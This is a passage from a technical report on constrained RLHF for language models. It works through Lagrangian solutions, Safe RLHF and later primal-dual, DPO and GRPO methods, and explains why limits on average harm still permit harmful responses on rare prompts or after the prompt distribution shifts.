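In the example, *ba* has the value 3 and *bb* has the value 4 − 3.54 = 0.46. The prefix *b* has the value ln(½e³ + ½e^0.46), or 2.38. The same calculation gives 1.62 for the prefix *a* and 2.07 for the prompt alone. The first token is therefore *b* with probability ½e^(2.38 − 2.07), or 0.68, and after *b* the next token is *b* with probability ½e^(0.46 − 2.38), or 0.073. Multiplying the two gives 0.05, the correct probability of *bb*.

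Without the limit, those probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.73. The penalty on *bb* makes even the first *b* less likely, although a response that starts with *b* may be harmless. In a real model, the same effect would make the policy less likely to produce openings that often lead to harmful text.

The values have to be these logarithms of averages, not the average scores that the reference model would go on to get from each prefix. Zhang notes that token probabilities computed from the average scores generally don't multiply to the right response probabilities. In the example, using the average scores gives *bb* a probability of 0.041, so the policy stays within the limit but isn't the best one.

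For a real language model, nobody can run the exact calculation, because it goes through every possible continuation. Training only approximates it.

### Why harmful responses stay possible

As in ordinary RLHF, the exponential is never zero, so at any finite price the best constrained policy can still write every harmful response that the reference model can produce. Suppose all rewards lie between −*R* and *R* and all costs between 0 and *C*. Then for every response,

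$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-(2R+\lambda C)/\beta}\;>\;0\quad\text{whenever } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)>0.$$

A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small, so the reference model can produce practically any text. Some sampling programs discard the least likely tokens, which removes some responses, but that step is separate from the constrained training.

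At a limit of 0.05, someone who submits the prompt 14 times has a better-than-even chance of getting *bb* at least once. At a limit of one in a million, a service that answers the prompt a million times a day will write *bb* about once a day. A Lagrange multiplier of 100 would reduce the probability of *bb* to about 7 in 10⁴⁴, so nobody would ever see it, but that multiplier is right only for a limit that strict. Each further tenfold reduction in the limit raises the multiplier by only about 2.3 times β, so in theory very strict limits need only a modestly larger multiplier, as long as the cost function is exactly right.

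As the penalty grows without bound, the policy approaches one that never writes *bb* and gives the other three responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. That policy is the best one under a limit of zero, but no finite penalty produces it. Cohen and colleagues accordingly call such a reward penalty a "(soft) constraint".

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) start from the stricter problem, in which every response must have a cost of at most zero. They call it hard to solve with neural networks and, like many earlier papers, limit the expected cost instead. The theorems about Lagrange multipliers and closed-form solutions concern this easier, expected-cost problem.

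### Dependence on the starting distribution

Without a limit, the solution for one prompt doesn't depend on the others. Du and colleagues point out that the best policy therefore doesn't depend on the distribution of prompts. A limit changes this because it applies to the average over prompts, so one Lagrange multiplier has to work for every prompt.

Suppose the model receives both the dangerous four-response prompt and a second prompt that can't lead to anything harmful. If both are equally common, *bb* can appear in 10% of responses to the dangerous prompt without exceeding the overall limit of 5%, and the Lagrange multiplier falls from 3.54 to 2.79. If only 5% of prompts are dangerous, *bb* appears in 0.05 × 0.644, or 3.2%, of all responses even when the multiplier is zero. The limit then has no effect, and the best policy writes *bb* in 64% of its responses to the dangerous prompt. If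 the same model later receives only dangerous prompts, its overall rate of *bb* will be almost 13 times the limit.

In constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), there is generally no single policy that is best for every starting distribution. In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) show how to use the Lagrange multiplier and values computed for one distribution to bound the best reward under another, without solving the problem again. A developer can use this bound to see how much reward the old policy may be missing, but not whether the policy still meets the limit, which matters more for safety.

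They also mention a solution, which is to let the policy depend on the starting state and solve a separate problem for each one. A language model's policy can already depend on the starting state, because the prefix always includes the prompt. But the number of prompts makes it hard to solve a separate problem for each.

Bellman's principle, which underlies most methods for solving Markov decision processes, holds that a policy that is best from the starting state is also best from every state it can reach. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that this can fail when an expected frequency is limited.

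Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe Haviv's example. The process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability 1/2, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the policy does. Otherwise it reaches a state *y*, where the policy chooses between an action that earns $10 per step and one that earns $20 but leads to bad states 10% of the time. Taking the $20 action gives an overall average of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which is over the limit, so the policy has to take the $10 action. But a process that started in *y* could take the $20 action, since 10% is below the limit.

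This is because the unlucky runs have used up most of the allowance. Chong and colleagues calculate that only 5% is left for *y*. They also give an example with the opposite effect, in which the limit applies to the risk of going broke. If the chance of winning a lottery is below 1 in 11, the best policy is to squander the winnings, because winning is so rare that what happens afterwards barely affects the average.

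Bellman's principle also fails in the four-response example. After the first *b*, the best policy writes a second *b* with probability 0.073, above the limit of 0.05. It meets the limit overall by sometimes starting with *a*. If a developer fills in the first *b* and the model continues from there, the expected cost exceeds the limit.

This is consistent with the backward calculation, which treats λ as fixed. Chong and colleagues prove that, at the right value of λ, Bellman's equation for the reward minus λ times the constrained quantity holds in every state the policy can reach. The same λ therefore applies from one prefix to the next, although the limit does not carry over.

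Haviv restores the principle by applying the limit to each run of the process separately, but the problem then sometimes has no solution. Chong and colleagues note that in Haviv's example, no policy can keep every run below 12.5%, because half of the runs end up in the 20% region.

### The argument as numbered premises

The argument from Markov states to safe conversations needs the following premises:

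1. The prefix is a Markov state, so text generation is a CMDP.
2. The cost measures the true harm of a response.
3. Training reaches the constrained optimum.
4. A limit on expected cost is the limit people want.
5. Prompts in deployment follow the same distribution as prompts in training.
6. The process ends after one response.

The intended conclusion is that every conversation stays within the limit.

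The Markov premise holds by definition as long as the state is the full prefix. The premise about cost matters because the closed-form solution reduces the probability only of text that the cost model scores as harmful. If the cost model mistakenly gave *bb* a cost of zero, the best policy would write it 64% of the time and still appear to meet the limit.

Reaching the optimum is harder than the formulas imply, because they allow any policy and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network loses almost nothing, but their bound on the error grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, the value that suits text. For responses of limited length, errors in the next-token probabilities can add up. If the probabilities for each token are off by a total of 0.001, then over 1,000 tokens the chance of a harmful response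 could be off by 0.39 in the worst case, though actual errors may largely cancel out.

If the process continues after one response, the user's next message becomes part of the text, but the policy doesn't choose it. The same applies to tool output. Zhang notes that generation with tools has deterministic transitions only if the earlier text fully determines each tool's output. Otherwise, the policy can't reweight whole conversations as the closed-form solution requires, because it doesn't control all of the text.

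In the four-response example, every premise except the fourth is true by construction. The state is the full prefix, the cost is exactly right, the policy is the exact optimum, the only prompt is the one used in training, and the process stops after two tokens. The policy still generates *bb* in one response out of twenty.

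## How language models are fine-tuned under a constraint

In the four-response example, a formula gave the exact optimal policy. Training a language model instead adjusts billions of weights in small steps, using a limited sample of responses. The third premise requires training to reach the constrained optimum, and whether it does depends on the algorithm and on what the network can represent.

### The Safe RLHF loop

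Dai and colleagues were the first to apply constrained reinforcement learning to RLHF. They wanted every response to be harmless but settled for a limit on the average cost, which is easier to train for. Their training loop has four steps:

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. The program adjusts the language model's weights so that responses with a high value of *r* − λ*c* become more likely.
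4. The program raises the multiplier λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

In its basic form, the last step is

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat c-d)\big)$$

where *ĉ* is the average cost of recent responses, *d* is the limit and η is the step size. This is called a primal-dual method, because it updates the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) in turn.

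In the four-response example, the policy without a limit writes *bb* 64% of the time. With a limit of 5% and η = 1, the first update raises λ from 0 to 0.59. If training then found the best policy for that λ, the rate of *bb* would fall to 50%, and the next update would raise λ to 1.04. Further updates would bring λ to 3.54, the correct value.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion weights, in three rounds. In each round they collected new human judgements and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness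 and about 80% on harmlessness.

These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new prompts and data, so they don't show how much the multiplier contributed. A separate experiment compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well. This is a little surprising, because with the right fixed weight, the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one. But Dai and colleagues tested no weight between 2 and 5, and Du and colleagues later got good results with fixed multipliers of 2, 3 and 4. The adjustable multiplier may mainly have saved Dai and colleagues from guessing the right value.

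Safe RLHF proves no theorem about the model it produces. Later methods mostly keep its training loop and change one or two steps, either to make training more stable or to prove something about the resulting model.

### Why the policy and the multiplier can oscillate

In practice, the program takes only a few steps towards the best policy for the current λ before updating λ. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful responses become rarer, but λ may be far too high by the time the cost has fallen to the limit. In that case the cost keeps falling, λ drops, and harmful responses become common again.

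Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple game to explain the problem. In its smallest version, one player changes *x* to increase the product *xy*, while the other changes *y* to decrease it. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0. If both players move at the same time, with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01. After 1,000 steps, they are about 145 times as far from it as at the start.

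Li and colleagues also tested a small constrained RLHF problem with two possible responses. The constraint allows the higher-reward response at most 30% of the time, which is exactly how often the reference model produces it. The best policy is therefore the reference model, but the standard method kept oscillating instead of converging to it.

The step size was 0.6, which is large for this problem. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. By a rough calculation, if both updates happen at once, this pull would damp small oscillations at any step size below about 0.24. A developer can therefore avoid some oscillation by using a smaller step size, but for a large model it is hard to know in advance how small it must be.

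Li and colleagues instead use an "optimistic" update, which anticipates the next step. If the average cost was 0.10 above the limit last time and is 0.06 above it now, the standard method raises λ in proportion to 0.06. The optimistic method uses 2 × 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the rise in λ slows before the cost reaches the limit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) had already tested this kind of update on a small constrained problem. The standard method oscillated and so ended with a policy that violated the constraint, while the optimistic method hardly oscillated and came close to the best policy.

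Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the constrained optimum for ideal policies, which can give any probability to any response. For neural networks, they prove only that it ends up in a region around the optimum. The size of that region depends partly on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. That probability is at most one divided by the number of possible responses, so it is extremely small for text.

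On Alpaca-7B, the optimistic method met the safety constraint, while the standard method ended with worse safety scores. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment doesn't show how often oscillation harms ordinary training runs. They also applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier.

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) avoids an oscillating multiplier by using a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. A typical barrier is −ln(*d* − *c*) multiplied by a small constant, where *d* is the limit and *c* is the cost. With a limit of 0.05, −ln(*d* − *c*) is 4.6 when the cost is 0.04 and 6.9 when it is 0.049. The barrier is undefined above the limit, so training has to start from a model that already meets the constraint, or first find one.

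### Averages of policies and averages of weights

Many convergence proofs avoid oscillation by making a claim about the average of all the policies in a training run. If the policies circle the optimum, their average can be close to it even when no single policy is.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the average is a "mixture policy", which picks one of the saved policies at random and uses it. Suppose half the saved policies write *bb* in 10% of responses and the other half never write it. The mixture meets the 5% limit exactly, but a developer who picks one policy at random and releases it has an even chance of releasing a model at twice the limit. The theorem gives no guarantee for the last policy, which is the one most developers release.

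A company could instead choose one of the saved models separately for each prompt. This would meet the limit on average, but the company would have to store all the models. A thousand copies of a model with seven billion weights take up about 14 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Averaging the weights would give a single model, but not the average policy. For example, suppose a network with two weights, *u* and *v*, writes a harmful token with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*uv*)). The probability is 1.8% both when *u* = 2 and *v* = −2 and when *u* = −2 and *v* = 2. Averaging these weights gives *u* = *v* = 0, which raises the probability to 50%. Models saved during one training run are usually much more alike than these two, so averaging their weights may work well, but the theorems about mixtures don't cover it.

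Lu and colleagues instead prove results about the final policy. Earlier proofs of this kind often assumed that the process could start in any state, which for text would mean that the training prompts include every possible half-written response. Lu and colleagues don't need this assumption, but their results apply only to policies with a separate adjustable number for every state and action, or to policies that adjust the weights on a fixed set of features. The results don't apply to language models, which also learn their features.

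### The parametrisation gap

Even a perfect algorithm can only choose among the policies that the network can represent. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, bound the effect of this restriction. Their constraints require certain scores to be high enough, so they write each one as 𝔼[*g*] ≥ 0, where *g* is the score minus its required minimum. They make three assumptions:

- The reward and every *g* lie between −*B* and *B*.
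- For any policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it on every prompt. The number ν, called the parametrisation gap, limits both the total difference in response probabilities and the difference in KL penalty.
- Some setting of the weights meets every constraint with more than *B*ν to spare.

The theorem then states that

$$0\;\le\;D^\star-P^\star\;\le\;\big(\beta+B+B\,\lVert\lambda^\star_\nu\rVert_1\big)\,\nu.$$

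Here *P*\* is the best value (reward minus KL penalty) that the network can achieve within the constraints. *D*\* is the lowest upper bound on *P*\* that any choice of multipliers gives. The last factor in the bracket is the sum of the best multipliers for a stricter ideal problem, in which every requirement is higher by *B*ν.

The proof starts from the ideal policy for that stricter problem. A network within ν of this policy still meets the original requirements, and its value is lower by at most (*B* + β)ν. Making the requirements stricter lowers the optimal value by at most *B*ν times the sum of the multipliers, because each multiplier measures how fast that value falls as its constraint is tightened. *D*\* can't exceed the ideal optimum, because the network can represent only some of the policies. With *B* = 1, β = 0.1, multipliers that add up to 2 and ν = 0.01, *D*\* is at most 0.031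 below the ideal optimum.

Taken literally, the second assumption is far too strong. Suppose a policy answers every prompt with "yes" or "no" according to an arbitrary list. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. Once there are more than 112 billion prompts, there are more lists than settings, so for some list the network can't favour the listed answer on every prompt, and ν is at least 1. A vocabulary of 160,000 tokens gives about four quadrillion three-token prompts, which is well over 112 billion.

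The proof only requires the network to come close to one policy, the ideal one for the stricter problem, which is presumably much more regular than an arbitrary list. But it is hard to check how close a network comes, because nobody can write out the ideal policy for comparison.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, had proved essentially the same bound a few months earlier. They point out that the bound compares two values and gives no method for finding a good policy, so they also bound the distance between the best multiplier for the network and the best multiplier for ideal policies. This second bound is proportional to √ν, so making the parametrisation gap a hundred times smaller shrinks the bound only tenfold.

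Zhang and colleagues' algorithm trains the language model as fully as possible with a fixed penalty for violating the constraints, measures how well the model meets them, adjusts the penalty and trains again. They prove that the resulting model nearly matches the ideal one in both reward and constraint scores, up to the parametrisation gap. The theorem applies to actual networks, but it assumes that each round of training finds the best possible weights for the current penalty, which real training does not guarantee.

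The available results are weaker for training in small steps. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proves that an alternating method approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the weights gives a first-order improvement. Such a point may be far from the best policy and may violate the constraint. The proof also requires the objective to curve downwards in the multiplier λ. The standard objective is linear in λ, so it needs an extra term for the proof to apply.

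Chen and colleagues trained models to turn questions into database queries. The reward was 1 for a query that returned the right result. Each of five constraints, including correct format and a query that runs, had to hold in at least 95% of responses. Trained on 5,000 examples, their 3-billion-parameter model answered 82.0% of questions correctly on one standard test, compared with 79.3% when they reran a method that uses hand-tuned rewards. A program can check all of these constraints, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work with constraints that depend on a learned estimate of harm.

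### Finding the multiplier first

Huang and colleagues avoid alternating updates by first minimising the dual function, using scored responses from the reference model. They then train the language model once with the resulting λ. The first stage is a small problem with one unknown per constraint, and a developer can reuse the same scores to try different limits or values of β. In one demonstration, Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and λ converged quickly.

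λ stays fixed while the model trains, so it cannot oscillate. The guarantee, however, applies to the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues note that the best multiplier for ideal policies may not be the best one for a network, so they repeat the process over several rounds.

Sampling can also make the estimated rate of harmful responses too low. Suppose that for every prompt the reference model writes a certain harmful response once in 10,000 tries, and that with β = 1 this response scores 10 points more than any other. Without a limit, the ideal policy would write it 69% of the time. But the response would appear among 128 samples for only 1.3% of prompts, so the estimated rate would also be about 1.3%. With a limit of 5%, the first stage would set λ to zero, applying no penalty.

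### Training on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows that if a trained model is the best policy for some reward, that reward equals β times the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

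Du and colleagues extend this to constraints. They first apply ordinary DPO to comparisons of helpfulness, which gives a model that implicitly contains the reward *r*. The formula for the constrained policy contains *r* − λ*c*, so once *r* is known, they can rearrange it to express the cost *c* in terms of the policy. They then train a second model on comparisons of harmfulness. People label a sample of this model's responses as safe or unsafe, the program updates λ, and the model trains again. The method needs two trained models, one fewer than Safe RLHF.

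Du and colleagues' theorem bounds the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit. One part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of training rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee applies to a mixture of the models from all the rounds, with one picked at random. It also assumes ideal policies, and they leave neural networks to future work. Another part of the bound grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵² possible ten-token responses, so no realistic amount of data would make the bound informative for text.

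The experiments used two simpler versions of the algorithm. One kept the multiplier λ fixed, and the other started from a model trained with λ = 2 and adjusted λ using an existing cost model, which took less than an hour. Both did better than the other methods on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. On the safety test, the final Safe RLHF model did better than Du and colleagues' versions but needed much more memory. These comparisons used reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released, which may have favoured the Safe RLHF model. Du and colleagues also ran a separate evaluation with GPT-4.

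### Constrained versions of GRPO

Recent work often uses GRPO, which scores several responses to a prompt against one another, for the policy step of the loop. Chen and colleagues did this for database queries, and *LACONIC* (2026) applies constrained reinforcement learning to response length.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found that combining reward and cost into one score first makes this standard deviation depend on λ. Raising the multiplier for one constraint then also rescales the reward and all the other constraints. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them.

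In a simple grid world with a 1% limit on each kind of violation, the separate version trained more stably and its violations rose towards the limit. In theory, the best policy has violations at the limit. The combined version kept violations near zero even though its multipliers were small.

Standardising rewards and costs separately also doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. If costs vary five times as much as rewards within a group, the new method removes that difference, although it was part of the objective. Rare violations are another problem, because a group without any violation provides no information about the constraint. With eight responses per group, a violation that occurs once in 10,000 responses appears in only 0.08% of groups.

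The analysis explains how the updates respond to the multipliers but doesn't prove that any model meets its limits. In mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method answered 88.7% of problems correctly while keeping solutions short. An older primal-dual method scored 89.1% with longer solutions, and a method with fixed weights scored 76.8%.

They also trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, with three constraints that each had to hold in 99% of cases. On difficult test scenes, the final model avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7% of cases and stayed within the drivable area in 92.8%. On a second, synthetic set of scenes, the figures were 85.3% and 83.0%. The test scenes were harder than the training scenes, so the model may have come closer to meeting the constraints during training.

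## What a limit on average harm allows

Suppose that training reaches the constrained optimum and that the cost correctly assigns 1 to every harmful response and 0 to every harmless one. The average cost is then the share of responses that are harmful, so a limit of 0.05 means that at most 5% of responses are harmful. This usually doesn't limit the probability that a particular prompt gets a harmful response.

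### What the limit implies for one prompt

Let *v*(*x*) be the violation rate of prompt *x*, which is the chance that the model's response to it is harmful. Let ρ(*x*) be the prompt's share of all traffic. An expected constraint, which limits the cost averaged over prompts and responses, requires

$$\sum_x \rho(x)\,v(x)\le d.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed *d*. Dividing by the share gives

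$$v(x)\le \frac{d}{\rho(x)}.$$

With a limit of 5%, a prompt that makes up half of all traffic has a violation rate of at most 10%, and a prompt that makes up a tenth has a rate of at most 50%. Once the share falls to 5% or below, the bound is at least 100% and so rules nothing out. Nor can a cleverer proof improve it, because a policy may use up the whole allowance on one prompt and behave perfectly on all the others. (Real cost models often give harmless responses negative scores, which can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation", and it makes even the bound above fail.)

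The shares add up to one, so fewer than 1/*d* prompts can have a share above *d*. A limit of 5% therefore restricts at most 19 individual prompts, however many exist. If the training distribution never produces a prompt, that prompt's share is zero, and the model could respond harmfully to it every time without affecting the average.

For a large chatbot, even 19 is too high. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. At that volume, a prompt would have to arrive more than 130 million times a day before a 5% limit restricted the responses to it. With a limit of one in a million, the threshold would be about 2,600 times a day.

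Some prompts recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines 197,217 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Removing duplicates shrank the set by about 20%, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes a template that appeared, with small variations, in 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a public collection. Since 384,336 conversations remained after near-duplicates were removed, the template made up at most about 17% of the collection. Even if all its variations counted as one prompt, a 5% limit would allow a violation rate of at least 29% on it. Long prompts repeat far less often, and after a few exchanges the prefix also contains the whole conversation so far. The bound therefore allows any violation rate for almost every conversation.

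The same argument applies to groups of prompts, and it gives a tighter bound for larger groups. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 29% of ChatGPT's use is practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice. A 5% limit on the same mix of prompts would keep the average violation rate in that group below about 17%. Computer programming makes up only 4.2% of messages, so every response in that group could be a violation without the overall average exceeding 5%.

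A limit on average harm can allow serious failures in a small but important group of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a model went from handling all of these messages well to handling all of them badly, its overall violation rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. An overall limit would have to be one in 40,000 to keep the violation rate for this group below 5%. OpenAI tests such conversations separately. On more than 1,000 difficult ones, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI picked hard cases, the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

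A limit on average harm also limits how much traffic can often get harmful responses. With a 5% limit, prompts that get a harmful response at least half the time can make up at most 10% of traffic, because a larger share would by itself push the average over 5%. But the limit doesn't restrict which prompts these are.

### Where the violations go

Under a limit on average harm, the best policy can use up nearly all of its allowance on a few prompts.

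Suppose there are two prompts, each with one harmless and one harmful response. The common prompt makes up 90% of traffic, and its harmful response has a reward 1 point higher than its harmless one. The rare prompt makes up the other 10%, and its gap is 6 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 6 means that people judging only helpfulness would prefer the harmful response 99.8% of the time, which could happen if it gave full instructions and the harmless response was a refusal. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the limit on average harm is 5%.

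The closed-form solution gives a prompt with reward gap *g* a violation rate of 1/(1 + e^(λ − *g*)). The multiplier therefore has to satisfy

$$\frac{0.9}{1+e^{\lambda-1}}+\frac{0.1}{1+e^{\lambda-6}}=0.05,$$

which gives λ ≈ 6.2.

| | Common prompt | Rare prompt | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Violation rate with no limit | 73% | 99.8% | 76% |
| Violation rate with a 5% limit | 0.55% | 45% | 5% |
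| Highest rate a 5% limit allows | 5.6% | 50% | 5% |
| Violation rate with a 0.1% limit | 0.006% | 0.94% | 0.1% |

The rare prompt accounts for 10% of the traffic but 90% of the harmful responses. Someone who sends the common prompt ten times has about a 5% chance of getting at least one harmful response, compared with 99.7% for the rare prompt.

A policy with a violation rate of 5% on both prompts would also meet the limit, but its expected reward would be 0.075 instead of 0.275. It would stay closer to the reference model, but its score after the KL penalty would still be 0.10 lower. The optimal violation rates are uneven because every harmful response counts equally toward the limit, but one on the rare prompt brings six times as much reward.

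Tightening the limit lowers the violation rate on both prompts but doesn't fix this imbalance. Both prompts share one multiplier, so the odds of a violation on the rare prompt are always e^(5/β) times the odds on the common one, or 148 times with β = 1. A smaller β makes this ratio larger. As β approaches zero, the best policy's violation rate approaches zero on the common prompt and one half on the rare one, the most that the limit allows. A very large β would bring the two rates close together, but it would also keep the model close to its reference in every other respect. In general, violations are most common where they earn the most reward and where the reference model was already likely to produce them.

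Holding each prompt to 5% would take two multipliers, 3.94 for the common prompt and 8.94 for the rare one. Training normally uses only one, as in the language-model experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the multiplier would need tuning for each prompt. It instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit. This removes the tuning, but results can still be uneven across prompts because the penalty depends on the average, as the paper acknowledges. In the two-prompt example, any fixed penalty weight above 6.2 leads to the same 0.55% and 45%.

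Research on simulated robots has measured a similar gap between averages and bad cases. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within a limit of 25. The usual update for the multiplier uses only the average, so it is the same for this policy as for one that has a cost of 10 every time. In one of their navigation tasks, an algorithm called CPO had an average cost of 19, while the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. The robots moved through randomly generated layouts rather than answering prompts, so these figures don't carry over to chatbots. A language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, which might make its violation rates more even across prompts than in the two-prompt example.

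### When the mix of prompts changes

A developer computes the average over one distribution of prompts, ρ, and users then send prompts from another, ρ′. A common measure of the distance between them is total variation, which is the share of traffic that would have to move from some prompts to others to turn one mix into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\rho,\rho')=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|\rho'(x)-\rho(x)\big|.$$

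If the model stays the same, its average violation rate on the new mix is at most *d* + TV(ρ, ρ′). The prompts that have become more common have together gained TV(ρ, ρ′) of the traffic, and at worst every response to that extra traffic is harmful. The prompts that have become rarer can't push the average up. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the same reasoning to bound how far an average score can change when a model's distribution of responses changes.

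In the two-prompt example, suppose the rare prompt's share rises from 10% to 20%. The total variation is 0.10, so the bound on average harm is 15%. The actual average is 9.5%, nearly twice the limit.

The bound is useful when the total variation is known and isn't much larger than the limit. Suppose a company adds a feature that will bring in 2% of its traffic, and the other 98% keeps its old mix. Then the total variation is at most 0.02, so if average harm was limited to 5% before, it is guaranteed to be at most 7% now, whatever people type into the new feature. A service that lets users choose only from a fixed menu of prompts can measure the total variation directly.

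The guarantee is weaker for open-ended chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later, so the total variation distance between those two months was at least 0.20. If a model were held to 5% average harm on the first mix of prompts, the guarantee on the second would be 25% at best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a shift of almost the same size on Chatbot Arena, where prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. These shifts weaken what a developer can promise based on the old average, though the figures don't suggest that the newer prompts were more dangerous.

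The 0.20 figure is a lower bound on the distance, because the prompts within each category can also change. A guarantee needs an upper bound, and comparing samples of prompts doesn't give a usable one. Only 7.3% of the December prompts on Chatbot Arena recurred exactly in January, so the total variation distance between the two samples is about 0.93. That distance might be similarly large even if the underlying distribution hadn't changed, because people rarely type the same thing twice.

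For strict limits, a better bound is that the average is at most *k* times *d* if no prompt becomes more than *k* times as common as before. With a limit of 0.1%, a total variation of 0.20 gives a bound of 20.1%, while *k* = 2 gives 0.2%. But any particular *k* is hard to justify when users are looking for weaknesses. If a prompt that always gets a harmful response grows from one in a million prompts to 1% of traffic, *k* is 10,000, and that prompt alone puts the average at ten times the limit. Chittepu and colleagues similarly warn, about their own guarantee, that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common and that users may reword their requests to avoid detection.

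### When an average is the right limit

Developers still have good reasons to limit the average, mainly that they can measure it. With 4,000 independent test prompts and costs of 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded values, gives 95% confidence that the true violation rate is at most 1.9 percentage points above the measured one. This holds however many prompts are possible, even though a sample reveals little about most individual prompts.

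Chittepu and colleagues ran their release test in 30 trials with δ = 0.1, and it never passed a model that exceeded the limit. If the test failed 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%.

A limit on average harm also keeps the problem convex, which means that any random mixture of two policies that meet the limit meets it too. Some limits that sound more protective lack this property. One example is a rule that prompts with a violation rate above 1% may make up at most 5% of traffic. One policy might always violate on a certain 5% of traffic and never elsewhere, and another might do the same on a different 5%. Both satisfy the rule, but a policy that picks one at random for each response has a violation rate of 50% on 10% of traffic, which breaks it. Huang and colleagues prove that the dual function is convex with an average limit, so a search that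 keeps moving downhill finds the right multiplier. This convexity applies to response probabilities; training a network's weights is not a convex problem under any of these limits. Limits on individual prompts are also convex, but they need a separate multiplier for each prompt.

Finally, for some harms, people should care about the average. If 5% of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages got a reply that wasted a minute of the reader's time, readers would lose about 250 years in total each day. Nobody would be much worse off, and it would hardly matter whose minutes they were. The total is the number of messages times the average, so limiting the average limits the total. Small factual slips, clumsy translations and needlessly long answers are similar.

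Such harms are minor for each person, and two of them are about twice as bad as one. Either it matters little who bears them, or the people affected can be compensated. The harm from bad replies to suicidal users may add up this way, but it is grave, falls on a small group and can't be undone. The harm from instructions for a dangerous weapon doesn't even add up this way, because the first response that reveals them may do most of the damage and a hundredth copy adds little.

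A limit on average harm can account for severity by giving worse responses a higher cost. If the weapon instructions have a cost of a million instead of 1, a limit of 0.05 allows them in at most one response in 20 million. In many cases the best policy would write them far less often than that. With λ = 6.2 and β = 1, a cost of 10 makes a response about 10²⁷ times less likely relative to harmless ones. But λ depends on what else the limit has to control. If the weapon instructions are the only responses with a cost, and the model would otherwise write them more often than the limit allows, the best policy again writes them as often as the limit allows. At 2.6 billion messages a day, that is about 130 sets of instructions a day.

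## Limits on each prompt, each response and the worst cases

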